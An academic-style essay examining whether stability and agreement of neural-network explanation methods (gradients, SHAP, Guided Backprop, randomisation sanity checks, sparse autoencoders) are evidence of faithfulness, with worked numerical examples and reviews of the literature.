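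In explanations, the core corresponds roughly to the way the network responds to its inputs, which a researcher can observe, and the variable part to the way each method represents a missing feature. If income ranks first whether a method replaces missing values with averages, zeros or values from other applicants, the result probably does not depend on the choice of replacement. It may still depend on something that all these methods do, such as creating combinations of feature values that never occur among real applicants.

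McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that a derivation reveals only a logical truth. An ideal reasoner already gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so learning one cannot make any other claim more probable. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real scientists are not ideal reasoners and often do not know which assumptions a result needs. When they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they have reason to give more credit to the assumptions that remain.

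This reply applies well to neural networks. A SHAP score follows mathematically from the network's weights, the input, the background data and the method's settings, but nobody can tell what it will be without running the computation, which makes running it much like performing an experiment on the network. Lehtinen holds that agreement among experiments contributes directly to empirical confirmation, while agreement among models needs additional evidence. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that the same analysis should cover both kinds of agreement. On either view, agreement among explanation methods can count as evidence about a network.

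Hancox-Li also answers the charge of ignoring data by pointing out that machine-learning models are built on data. This answer helps someone who wants to learn about the world from an explanation, but it does not help to establish faithfulness, because the relevant data for that are the network's own responses.

### How much stability should raise belief

Lehtinen also distinguishes between evidence that raises the probability of a claim and evidence that makes the claim probable, and argues that robustness provides only the first. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase:

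P(true | stable) = P(stable | true) × P(true) / P(stable),

where P(stable) includes the true explanations that are stable and the false ones that are.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 explanations are true and that 80 per cent of the true ones, or 240, are stable. If 20 per cent of the 700 false ones are also stable, that adds 140 stable explanations, and the probability that a stable explanation is true is 240/380, or 0.63. If 70 per cent of the false ones are stable, that adds 490 instead, and the probability is only 240/730, or 0.33, barely above the original 0.30. If more than 80 per cent of the false ones were stable, stability would make an explanation less likely to be true.

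How strongly stability supports an explanation depends on the ratio between the rates at which true and false explanations are stable. If 80 per cent of true explanations and 20 per cent of false ones are stable, stability is four times as common among the true ones. If 70 per cent of false explanations are stable, it is only 1.14 times as common. A reader therefore needs to know how often a method's false explanations are stable, as well as its true ones.

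An unstable result can be more informative than a stable one. In the case where 70 per cent of false explanations are stable, 60 true explanations and 210 false ones fail the test, so the probability that an unstable explanation is true is 60/270, or 0.22. Failing the test lowers that probability by eight percentage points, while passing raises it by three.

Repeating the test may not help. If true explanations pass a second test 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent, passing it would raise belief from 0.63 to 0.87, but only if the two tests are independent among true explanations and among false ones. If every false explanation that passed the first test will also pass the second, because the researcher has only drawn more noise of the same kind, the second pass does not raise belief.

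### Stability as a severe test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without assigning a probability to the hypothesis. She argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. A stability test is fairly severe if 20 per cent of false explanations pass it, but not if 70 per cent do.

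Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies this standard to explanations. He argues that most methods, including popular ones such as LIME and SHAP, do not estimate their error rates, so nobody can test their explanations severely or judge well between competing ones. For a stability test, the missing error rate is the share of false explanations that pass, which researchers can estimate by running the test on cases where the true explanation is known.

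The choice of perturbation affects how severe the test is. If the change is so small that almost every explanation survives it, passing is weak evidence that the explanation is true. A larger change is not necessarily better, because it may alter the correct explanation. At the point (1.00, 0.99), for example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) passes a test with a radius of 0.005 and fails one with a radius of 0.01, although it correctly describes the function on each side of the tie. A method that always scores both inputs 0.5 passes both tests, although those scores are not the gradient on either side of the tie.

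### Schuster and Boge's criteria

A test that rewards only sameness will always favour a method that ignores the model. Schuster and Boge take Levins's argument as their starting point and try to close this gap with a second kind of requirement. They first examine each method on its own, under the name *explanation method robustness*. Let z stand for a case, meaning an input together with the model's output, and let X(z) be the explanation of that case. A method must satisfy two conditions:

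- *similar explanations for similar cases:* if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ;
- *different explanations for different cases:* if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′.

Here d′ is a distance between cases, d is a distance between explanations, and the four limits depend on the context. Similar conditions apply to whole models. For example, two similarly trained image networks should receive similar explanations, while networks with very different architectures should presumably receive different ones.

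Because a case includes the output, two nearly identical images can count as different cases if the network classifies them differently. A method that gives both the same explanation would hide that a tiny change reversed the decision. A method exaggerates the network's sensitivity if it gives very different explanations to two images that the network treats alike.

Only methods that pass these tests go on to the second stage, *explanatory robustness*, in which different methods must agree:

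d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε.

X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, and φ converts one into the format of the other, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. One method's explanation of a case should also differ from the other's explanation of a clearly different case, to show that the methods don't agree regardless of the case. Schuster and Boge put the tests of single methods first because agreement between unreliable methods might be a coincidence.

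In Bayesian terms, requiring different explanations for different cases should lower the share of false explanations that pass. If that share fell from 70 to 20 per cent and 80 per cent of true explanations still passed, the probability that a passing explanation is true would be 0.63 instead of 0.33. Schuster and Boge give no such rates because their study is purely conceptual.

However, true explanations may not always pass. The linear model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ has the gradient (1, 2, 3) at every input, even when the inputs and outputs differ greatly. A method that reports this gradient gives the exact effect of raising each feature by one unit, yet it violates the requirement to give different explanations for different cases. Schuster and Boge relax the requirement so that similar explanations of different cases need only be improbable, but for this model the probability of similar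 explanations is 1. They also allow exceptions for pairs of cases known to deserve the same explanation, but a researcher would already need to know something about the correct answer to use them.

Comparing methods raises a similar difficulty. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, and they rule out comparing a SHAP explanation of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one prediction. We also need a finer distinction, because the gradient and integrated gradients can give different scores for the same prediction and both be correct. Someone who counted this difference as a failure to agree would reject two accurate explanations.

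The conversion φ can create the opposite error. If it reduces each explanation to its top feature, two methods that choose at random among five features will agree 20 per cent of the time. To treat agreement as evidence, a researcher needs to know how often methods would agree by chance.

### Reproducible interpretations

Lee and colleagues extend the argument from attributions to claims about a network's internal mechanisms. They want a method to find the same mechanism in different runs and under small changes, because a finding that cannot be reproduced may be noise. Without this requirement, they argue, many interpretations can fit the same behaviour. Interpretations that meet it should help to uncover the causes of the behaviour, and robust interpretations from different methods should share some findings.

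Lee and colleagues mostly expect, rather than demonstrate, that reproducible interpretations are faithful. They cite a 2021 study by Yin and colleagues in support, and they grant that how stable an interpretation appears can depend on how faithfulness is measured. Their argument, like Levins's, requires the methods to be independent, because methods that share a fault could produce the same false finding.

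Their example of the neuron that might represent either "doctor" or "male" shows how much depends on what a researcher varies. More sentences about male doctors cannot separate the two readings, but a sentence about a female doctor can, because the neuron should respond only if it represents "doctor".

Lee and colleagues use "reproducible" in two ways. When they introduce the example, they ask that an interpretation also hold on inputs unlike the training data, which would eliminate one of the readings. Later, they write that both readings are reproducible and can only be told apart by testing their different predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The first, stricter use makes reproducibility a much better sign of faithfulness, because it tests the interpretation on cases where a false reading would fail.

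Such failures do occur. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations down into a small number of active features. On chat data, one feature seemed to represent the model's refusal to answer, but on ordinary web text it no longer did. Lee and colleagues also compare four families of methods and rate only probing as clearly reproducible. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations. They rate none of the four as clearly falsifiable, reproducible and predictive at once.

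## Stable explanations that are false

A method that returns the scores (2, 2, 2) for every three-input model and every input is perfectly stable. Its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity are all 0, and its output doesn't change with a new seed, a retrained model or a fresh sample of data. For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), the scores even add up to the output of 6, but the correct attribution is (1, 2, 3). Setting one feature at a time to zero lowers the output by 1, 2 or 3, while the constant explanation predicts a drop of 2 each time, so its infidelity over these three changes is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

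Swapping the weights of the first and third features changes the correct attribution to (3, 2, 1), but the method's scores remain (2, 2, 2). A test that perturbs only the input cannot detect that the method would give the same scores for any other model, because the test never changes the model.

An edge detector is a less obvious source of stable but false explanations. This classical image-processing tool marks sharp changes in brightness, and its output depends only on the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge-detector output with the maps that several attribution methods produced for an image classifier, and found a striking resemblance. Objects in photographs usually have clear outlines, so the edges tend to fall on whatever a viewer already believes is the reason for the classification.

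### Attribution maps that survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested which attribution methods behave like edge detectors. They divided Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five predictions include the right label for 93.9 per cent of test photographs, into 17 blocks. Starting at the output, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one block after another, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the attribution map and compared it with the original. In a separate test they randomised each layer on its own and kept the rest as trained. They repeated both tests on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing.

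Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM changed when the weights were randomized. GradCAM highlights coarse regions according to how much the last convolutional layer's activations there affect the class score. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and so did maps that combine it with GradCAM.

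After several blocks of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the maps produced by integrated gradients and by the product of gradient and input. The rank correlation stayed high if one ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so a black pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 from any network, while a bright pixel can get a large score of either sign.

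In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues changed the training data instead, shuffling the labels and training networks to memorise them. The networks were over 95 per cent accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Such a network has learned nothing about what a 0 looks like, but its Guided Backprop map of a 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced part of the Guided Backprop result to a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the paper's corrected runs, randomising the last layer still left the maps unchanged. A method that disregards the last layer cannot explain a classification faithfully, because that layer determines which class the network predicts.

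### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

To compute a gradient, a program starts from the class score and works back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes back only through units whose input was positive. Guided Backprop also sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back.

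*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backprop's extra step approximately reproduces the input image in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. A two-pixel patch with the values (1, 0) shows why. Each random filter is a pair of weights, and it responds to the patch only if its first weight is positive. Its second weight is as often positive as negative, so the average of the responding filters is proportional to (1, 0), the patch itself. The ordinary gradient sums these filters, weighted by the next layer's weights. About half of those weights are negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backprop drops the filters with negative weights, and the rest add up to a copy of the patch.

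In a trained network, the early filters respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so the copy loses its flat areas and looks like a clean drawing of the object. The filtering is almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues gave a trained network a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the predicted class and for randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed greatly, while the Guided Backprop maps were nearly identical, and the same contrast held on average over 10,000 images. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised only the dense layers above them, the Guided Backprop map hardly changed.

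They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backprop map hardly changed. Guided Backprop would have scored better on this pair in a stability test that allowed the predicted class to change, because its map did not reflect the change in class.

### How repeated multiplication erases the class

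Several other methods replace the gradient with their own rule for passing scores back through the layers. Sixt and colleagues analysed a common one, the z⁺-rule, which passes back only positive contributions. In effect, it multiplies the scores by one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, multiplying by many such matrices gives the scores the same direction, whatever their starting values.

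Suppose that the network has two classes and that each layer multiplies the scores by

[[2, 1], [1, 2]].

An explanation of the first class starts from (1, 0) and an explanation of the second from (0, 1). One layer turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2), so two-thirds of the credit goes to a different feature for each class. Two layers give (5, 4) and (4, 5), and three give (14, 13) and (13, 14), the columns of the matrix's cube. The credit is now split 51.9% to 48.1% for the first class and the reverse for the second. Each further layer cuts the difference between the two shares to a third, and after ten layers they differ by less than 0.002 percentage points.

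Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. The cube of [[2, −1], [1, 2]] has the columns (2, 11) and (−11, 2), which are still at right angles. However, the cube of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] has the columns (14, −13) and (−13, 14), so the two explanations show almost the same pattern with the signs reversed. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in practice when randomising the last layer merely flipped the sign of one method's map.

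They tested the idea on 200 photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. They measured similarity with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. The index was very close to 1 for methods with this problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Of the methods they tested that use modified rules, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores influence each other, did not have the problem. The matrix argument does not cover Guided Backprop, since setting negative values to zero is not a matrix multiplication, and for that method they accept Nie and colleagues' account.

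*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that these maps represent the input information that the network used, not a score for each input. On that reading, the maps may show something accurately, but a user who takes a bright pixel to mean "this counted towards *cat* rather than *dog*" is still mistaken. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed partly because the standard test images contain only one kind of object, so nobody needed the maps to tell two classes apart.

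### The dispute over randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) use the same feature of the images to object to the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do so too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks.

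Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one. In another, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted whichever one the network was trained to recognise. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

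Their result is compatible with that of Nie and colleagues. If a task never requires the baboon, the network's early filters can learn to discard it, and Guided Backprop does depend on those filters. Its maps may therefore show what the network has learned to ignore. Guided Backprop still gives almost the same map for every class, and none of these tasks required maps of two classes from the same network. The claim that it is independent of the model is too strong, but the claim that it barely depends on the later layers still holds.

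*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also raises the problem that random noise scores very well on these checks. SSIM depends on the covariance of two maps, which is zero on average if both are random, so a method that draws a new random pattern each time appears highly sensitive to the weights. The gradient of a deep network is itself noisy, which may explain part of its good result.

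Noise does well on the randomisation test and badly on stability, the reverse of the constant explanation. Requiring a method to pass both tests would exclude noise and the constant explanation, but not every worthless method. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and return the resulting pattern for every image. The pattern would never change with the input and would change completely with the weights, but it would provide no true information about the network. Only a requirement that different cases get different explanations, like Schuster and Boge's, would exclude it.

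The other problem is that a partly random network still does some of what it did before. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either, so the correct score for that pixel is 0 both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Large activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove a result about random weights that implies, for example, that if one of two groups of activations of equal size is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weak group matches the strong group's contribution at most about 3 per cent of the time when that contribution is positive. In networks with *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly alter the output, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

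Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a measure of faithfulness to show that the test can mislead. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. Over 1,000 photographs, Guided Backprop did substantially better on this measure than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it ranked below both on the randomisation test.

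That is weaker support for Guided Backprop than it seems. Blurring removes edges, and the photographs usually show one main object, so any method that marks that object's edges would probably do well. The experiment tests how well a map locates the evidence for the winning class, not how that evidence differs from the evidence for another class. Comparing maps for two classes, as Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues did, also avoids some of Binder and colleagues' criticism, because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

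Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether the weights affect an explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. They do not reject the principle that an explanation should depend on the weights. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) tries to repair the test instead of restricting its use. One version averages out noise by repeated sampling. The other replaces the comparison of maps with a measure of how much more complex an explanation becomes once all the weights are random. An explanation that is pure noise should show no increase, because it is just as complex before the weights are randomized.

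The choice of similarity measure remains a difficulty, as it does for stability. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports four measures for the same maps before and after full randomisation, three of which are shown here:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

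The maps from the first two methods barely change with the weights when measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores. But their top patches change about as much as they could, with an overlap close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The measures disagree because the maps are smooth, and cosine similarity can stay high when similar scores change order. For example, the lists (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

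*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts made by neural networks, compares the trained model's map with maps from five randomised models. It also compares the map with the input, a useful control that shows whether a method is merely reproducing the data. Integrated gradients did well on both comparisons.

An explanation can pass a perturbation test and still be false. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks in random order, one with a digit that determined the class and one with a fixed pattern that carried no information. The gradient, which passes the randomisation test, highlighted both blocks in networks trained in the standard way. Shah and colleagues attribute this to other images in the data, where the digit appears in the position occupied by the pattern in the image being explained. The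 gradient still gives the correct local slope at each pixel, but the usual reading, that the brightest pixels mattered most for this image, is false.

### Language models that have learned nothing

Newer methods can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models and of copies with random weights. They then used an automatic procedure to describe each feature in words and score the description by how well it identified the texts that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained models.

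If the scores measured what a model had learned, they should have fallen when random weights replaced the trained ones. They often did not, probably because text has structure of its own. A random network still gives different activations to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and a program can correctly describe when that feature is active. The description becomes false when a researcher presents the feature as a concept that the model learned in training and uses to produce its answers.

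The random copy provides the missing error rate from Watson's argument. Suppose 70 per cent of the features in the trained model receive a convincing description, and 65 per cent of those in the random copy do too. A convincing description is then only 1.08 times as common in the trained model, so it is very weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. Training another autoencoder with a different seed would not provide this comparison, because it would not change the model's weights.

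Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and an analysis that tests each one separately will flag some by chance. Repeating the analysis on the same scan would have flagged the same volumes.

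According to Méloux and colleagues, attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene inside a network can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a claim about what a network has learned, an untrained copy is an obvious alternative. An explanation of a random network may still be correct, though, because the network computes a definite function that a method can describe accurately.

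### Data that cannot separate two readings

An explanation can depend on the trained weights, hold in every repetition and still be wrong because no example in the data could have contradicted it. Lee and colleagues describe a neuron in a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one must, and the neuron causes the model to choose the masculine *el doctor*. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model infers gender from the profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", it only passes on a gender determined elsewhere in the model, and its activity is not a sign of bias.

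Every doctor in the imagined data is male and every male is a doctor, so the ratio of the probabilities of the explanations "doctor" and "male" doesn't change, however many of these sentences are tested. If "doctor" is false, only a sentence in which being a doctor and being male don't go together can show it. This could be a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, since only "male" predicts that the neuron will respond to the nurse. A sentence about a female nurse wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that the neuron won't respond.

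Real data are rarely so extreme, but rare exceptions are easy to miss. If one doctor in a hundred were a woman, a random sample of 100 sentences about doctors would contain no woman about 37 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues describe a real shortcut that went undetected in this way. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another did well on popular datasets, but the right answer could often be worked out from just one of the two sentences. Ordinary test questions could not distinguish a model that compared the sentences from one that did not, but showing the model only one sentence could.

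*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) describes this problem in BERT, a widely used language model. A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Within a single dataset, these sentences often suggested one simple concept. In another dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent a different concept, although the model had not changed. A researcher who kept drawing sentences from the first dataset could have kept confirming the first concept. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

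## Unstable explanations that are true

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and it is correct at both. A method that always reported (0.5, 0.5) would be stable but wrong at both. It would predict that raising either input by 0.001 raises the output by 0.0005, when the output actually rises by 0.001 for the larger input and doesn't change for the smaller one.

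No stable method can avoid such errors, because when a function's behaviour changes abruptly, a correct explanation of it has to change abruptly too. The two correct answers are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If an explanation stays the same at both points, its distances from the two correct answers add up to at least √2, so it is off by at least 0.7 at one of the points. An explanation within 0.1 of the correct answer at both points has to change by at least 1.41 − 0.2 = 1.21 between them.

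In an appendix to their study of gradients, Shah and colleagues write that neither stability nor fidelity, their word for faithfulness, implies the other. A constant explanation is stable but not faithful, and any faithful explanation of an unstable model must be unstable. "Unstable" must mean here that the output's response to each input changes, not the output itself, because the max function returns 1.00 at both points. The example therefore contradicts the assumption behind Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement, that similar inputs with similar outputs call for similar explanations.

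### The size of the change

The gradient is exact only for changes too small to reach the tie. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient predicts that lowering x₁ by 0.02 will lower the output by 0.02. The output actually falls by only 0.01, because x₂ becomes the larger input once x₁ drops below 0.99.

To answer the question correctly, one divides the real fall by the drop, which gives the first input a score of 0.5. Dropping x₂ by 0.02 has no effect, so the correct explanation is (0.5, 0) at this point and (0, 0.5) at the other. These are only half as far apart as the two gradients. For larger drops, the correct explanations are closer still:

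| Drop in the larger input | Fall according to the gradient | Real fall | Correct score | Distance between the correct explanations at the two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Instability is therefore a useful warning to anyone who plans to act on a gradient. A loan applicant who could raise her income by a tenth needs to know the effect of that rise, and she can't work that out from a slope that holds only for a few pounds. But the instability shows only that the gradient holds over a small range, and within that range the gradient is still correct.

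### Maps that move while the class stays the same

Ghorbani and colleagues found much the same behaviour in image classifiers. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and explained each one with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. When they randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. Changes of the same size designed to alter the explanation had a much larger effect, although the predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlights shifted to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

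Under random noise, the maps would look less fragile than the figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged and disturbed only small pockets, which fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that highlights often move by a single pixel. The designed changes, however, moved the highlights across the picture.

Influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most, gave similar results. Across 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a designed change left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. Random changes lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

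Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gradient maps to the fragility of the network itself, rather than to broken methods. They write that a gradient map "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs". This is a complete defence of the gradient, since its definition fixes the right answer. The defence is less helpful in their own example of a clinician who might use a highlighted region of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. The clinician is not interested in infinitesimal changes to pixels, and could still biopsy the wrong place when using an exact map.

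It is hard to check whether a network processes two nearly identical inputs differently, because the usual tool is the same attribution map whose reliability is in doubt. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using a model in which the words it relies on are known. One part of the model selects about 20 per cent of the words in a film review, and a second part classifies the review as positive or negative from those words alone. They then replaced a tenth of the words in each review with similar ones, searching for versions that changed the selection but not the classification. For 31.8 per cent of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. With a fifth of the words replaced, the figure rose to 50.5 per cent.

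Changing every selected word is easier than it sounds, because the search looked for the worst case and a 20-word sentence has only about four selected words. The first part of the model also reads the whole review, so words it does not pass on may still influence which words it selects. But an explanation that named the same words for both versions would be false about which words reached the second part. Ju and colleagues add that an unchanged prediction proves little, since with two classes a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

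### Curvature and slope

A stricter test keeps all the class probabilities nearly constant, not only the predicted class. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. They could alter a photograph of a dog so that it looked the same but its attribution map closely resembled that of a cat. The classification never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

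They explain this with geometry. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient points in different directions at two places on the surface, the surface must bend between them. For a smooth network whose gradient does not vanish nearby, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q).

Here p and q are two inputs with the same output, h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, and λ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood. If the surface is a circle of radius 1, its curvature is 1, and a step of 0.01 along it changes h by at most 0.01. If the radius is 0.01, the curvature is 100, and the same step changes h by 0.96, just under the limit of 1. The surface can also fold back on itself, so two inputs can be close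 in straight-line distance but far apart along the surface.

For the max function, the inputs with output 1.00 form a right-angled corner at (1.00, 1.00), where the curvature is infinite. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on either side of this corner. ReLU networks have many such corners, so the bound sets no limit for them. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound for networks that use a rounded version of ReLU.

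Ghorbani and colleagues point to the number of pixels as a further cause. Suppose a model applies one curved function to a weighted sum of the pixels. If 50,000 pixels have equal weights and the weight vector has length 1, shifting each pixel by a tiny amount ε can move the sum by about 224ε, which changes the gradient. But in this model all the scores grow or shrink by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network combines several such sums.

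The curvature theorem covers only the gradient, but the experiments also succeeded with Guided Backprop. In Nie and colleagues' test, the Guided Backprop map hardly changed when an altered panda image changed class. A method can thus produce nearly the same map when the decision changes and a very different map after a change that leaves the decision alone. In that case, nobody can defend the unstable map as exact.

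For methods that compare outputs instead of slopes, stability depends on how steep the model is. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for SHAP in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If a model's outputs at two nearby inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs, the exact SHAP explanations differ by at most 2√d × L times that distance, where d is the number of features. The condition must also hold for the artificial inputs that SHAP creates by setting some features to zero. They prove a similar result for models that satisfy the condition only with a certain probability.

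The max function has L = 1, so with two features the limit is about 2.83 times the distance between the inputs. With a baseline of zero, x₁ adds 1.00 to the output at (1.00, 0.99) if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes after x₂, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.505. The SHAP explanation is (0.505, 0.495) at this point and (0.495, 0.505) at the other. These are 0.014 apart, the same distance as the inputs, so the ratio is 1. For the gradient, the ratio is 100. The SHAP and gradient explanations are both correct, but SHAP compares each input with zero, while the gradient compares it with a value very close to it.

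Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong constraint on L, a weak one and none. SHAP and two other methods that remove features were more stable when the constraint was stronger. The bound held throughout, but it was often loose and poorly predicts which method will be most stable. The bound for RISE, which averages the model's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input, is half that for SHAP, yet RISE was the least stable of the three. Constraining L also produces a different network, so a more stable explanation of the constrained network does not correct the explanation of the original one.

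### Gradients that vary when the decision does not

A gradient can exactly describe the wrong function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this objection to the common practice of taking the gradient of a class score. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, even if the added amount varies with the input.

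Suppose the scores are 2x₁ for "cat" and x₂ for "dog", and a third feature x₃ is unused. The gradient of the cat score is (2, 0, 0). Adding 10x₃ to both scores changes this gradient to (2, 0, 10), which ranks x₃ first, but leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x₃) instead makes the third entry swing between 10 and −10 as x₃ moves by about 0.0003. That gradient is very unstable but describes the cat score exactly, although its third entry is irrelevant to whether the model predicts cat or dog.

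*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a standard photograph classifier. An alteration of this kind strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from scores but did not change those computed from probabilities.

Taking the gradient of a probability, or of the difference between two scores, removes anything that all the scores share. In the example, the difference 2x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (2, −1, 0) no matter what is added to both scores, and the −1 shows that x₂ counts against "cat". But two models can still make practically the same decisions and have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a wave such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a classifier's loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the right answer, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by 10 for each feature.

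These are deliberate constructions, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly when nothing forces them to. But they also found a weakness in an ordinary network's gradients. They trained several versions of an image classifier, used each version's gradients to choose the pixels least important to the standard version, and replaced those pixels with the image's average value. The standard version kept more of its accuracy when the gradients came from a version trained with a penalty on large gradients than when they were its own. A network's own gradient is by definition accurate for tiny changes, but here it was a poorer guide to the effect of replacing whole pixels, just as the gradient of the max function is a poor guide to the effect of a drop of 0.02.

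### Disagreement on a single input

None of these defences works if the explanation changes while the model, input and settings stay the same, because the correct explanation then stays the same too. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) calls explanations "unstable" if they change between nearby inputs and "inconsistent" if they change between runs on the same input.

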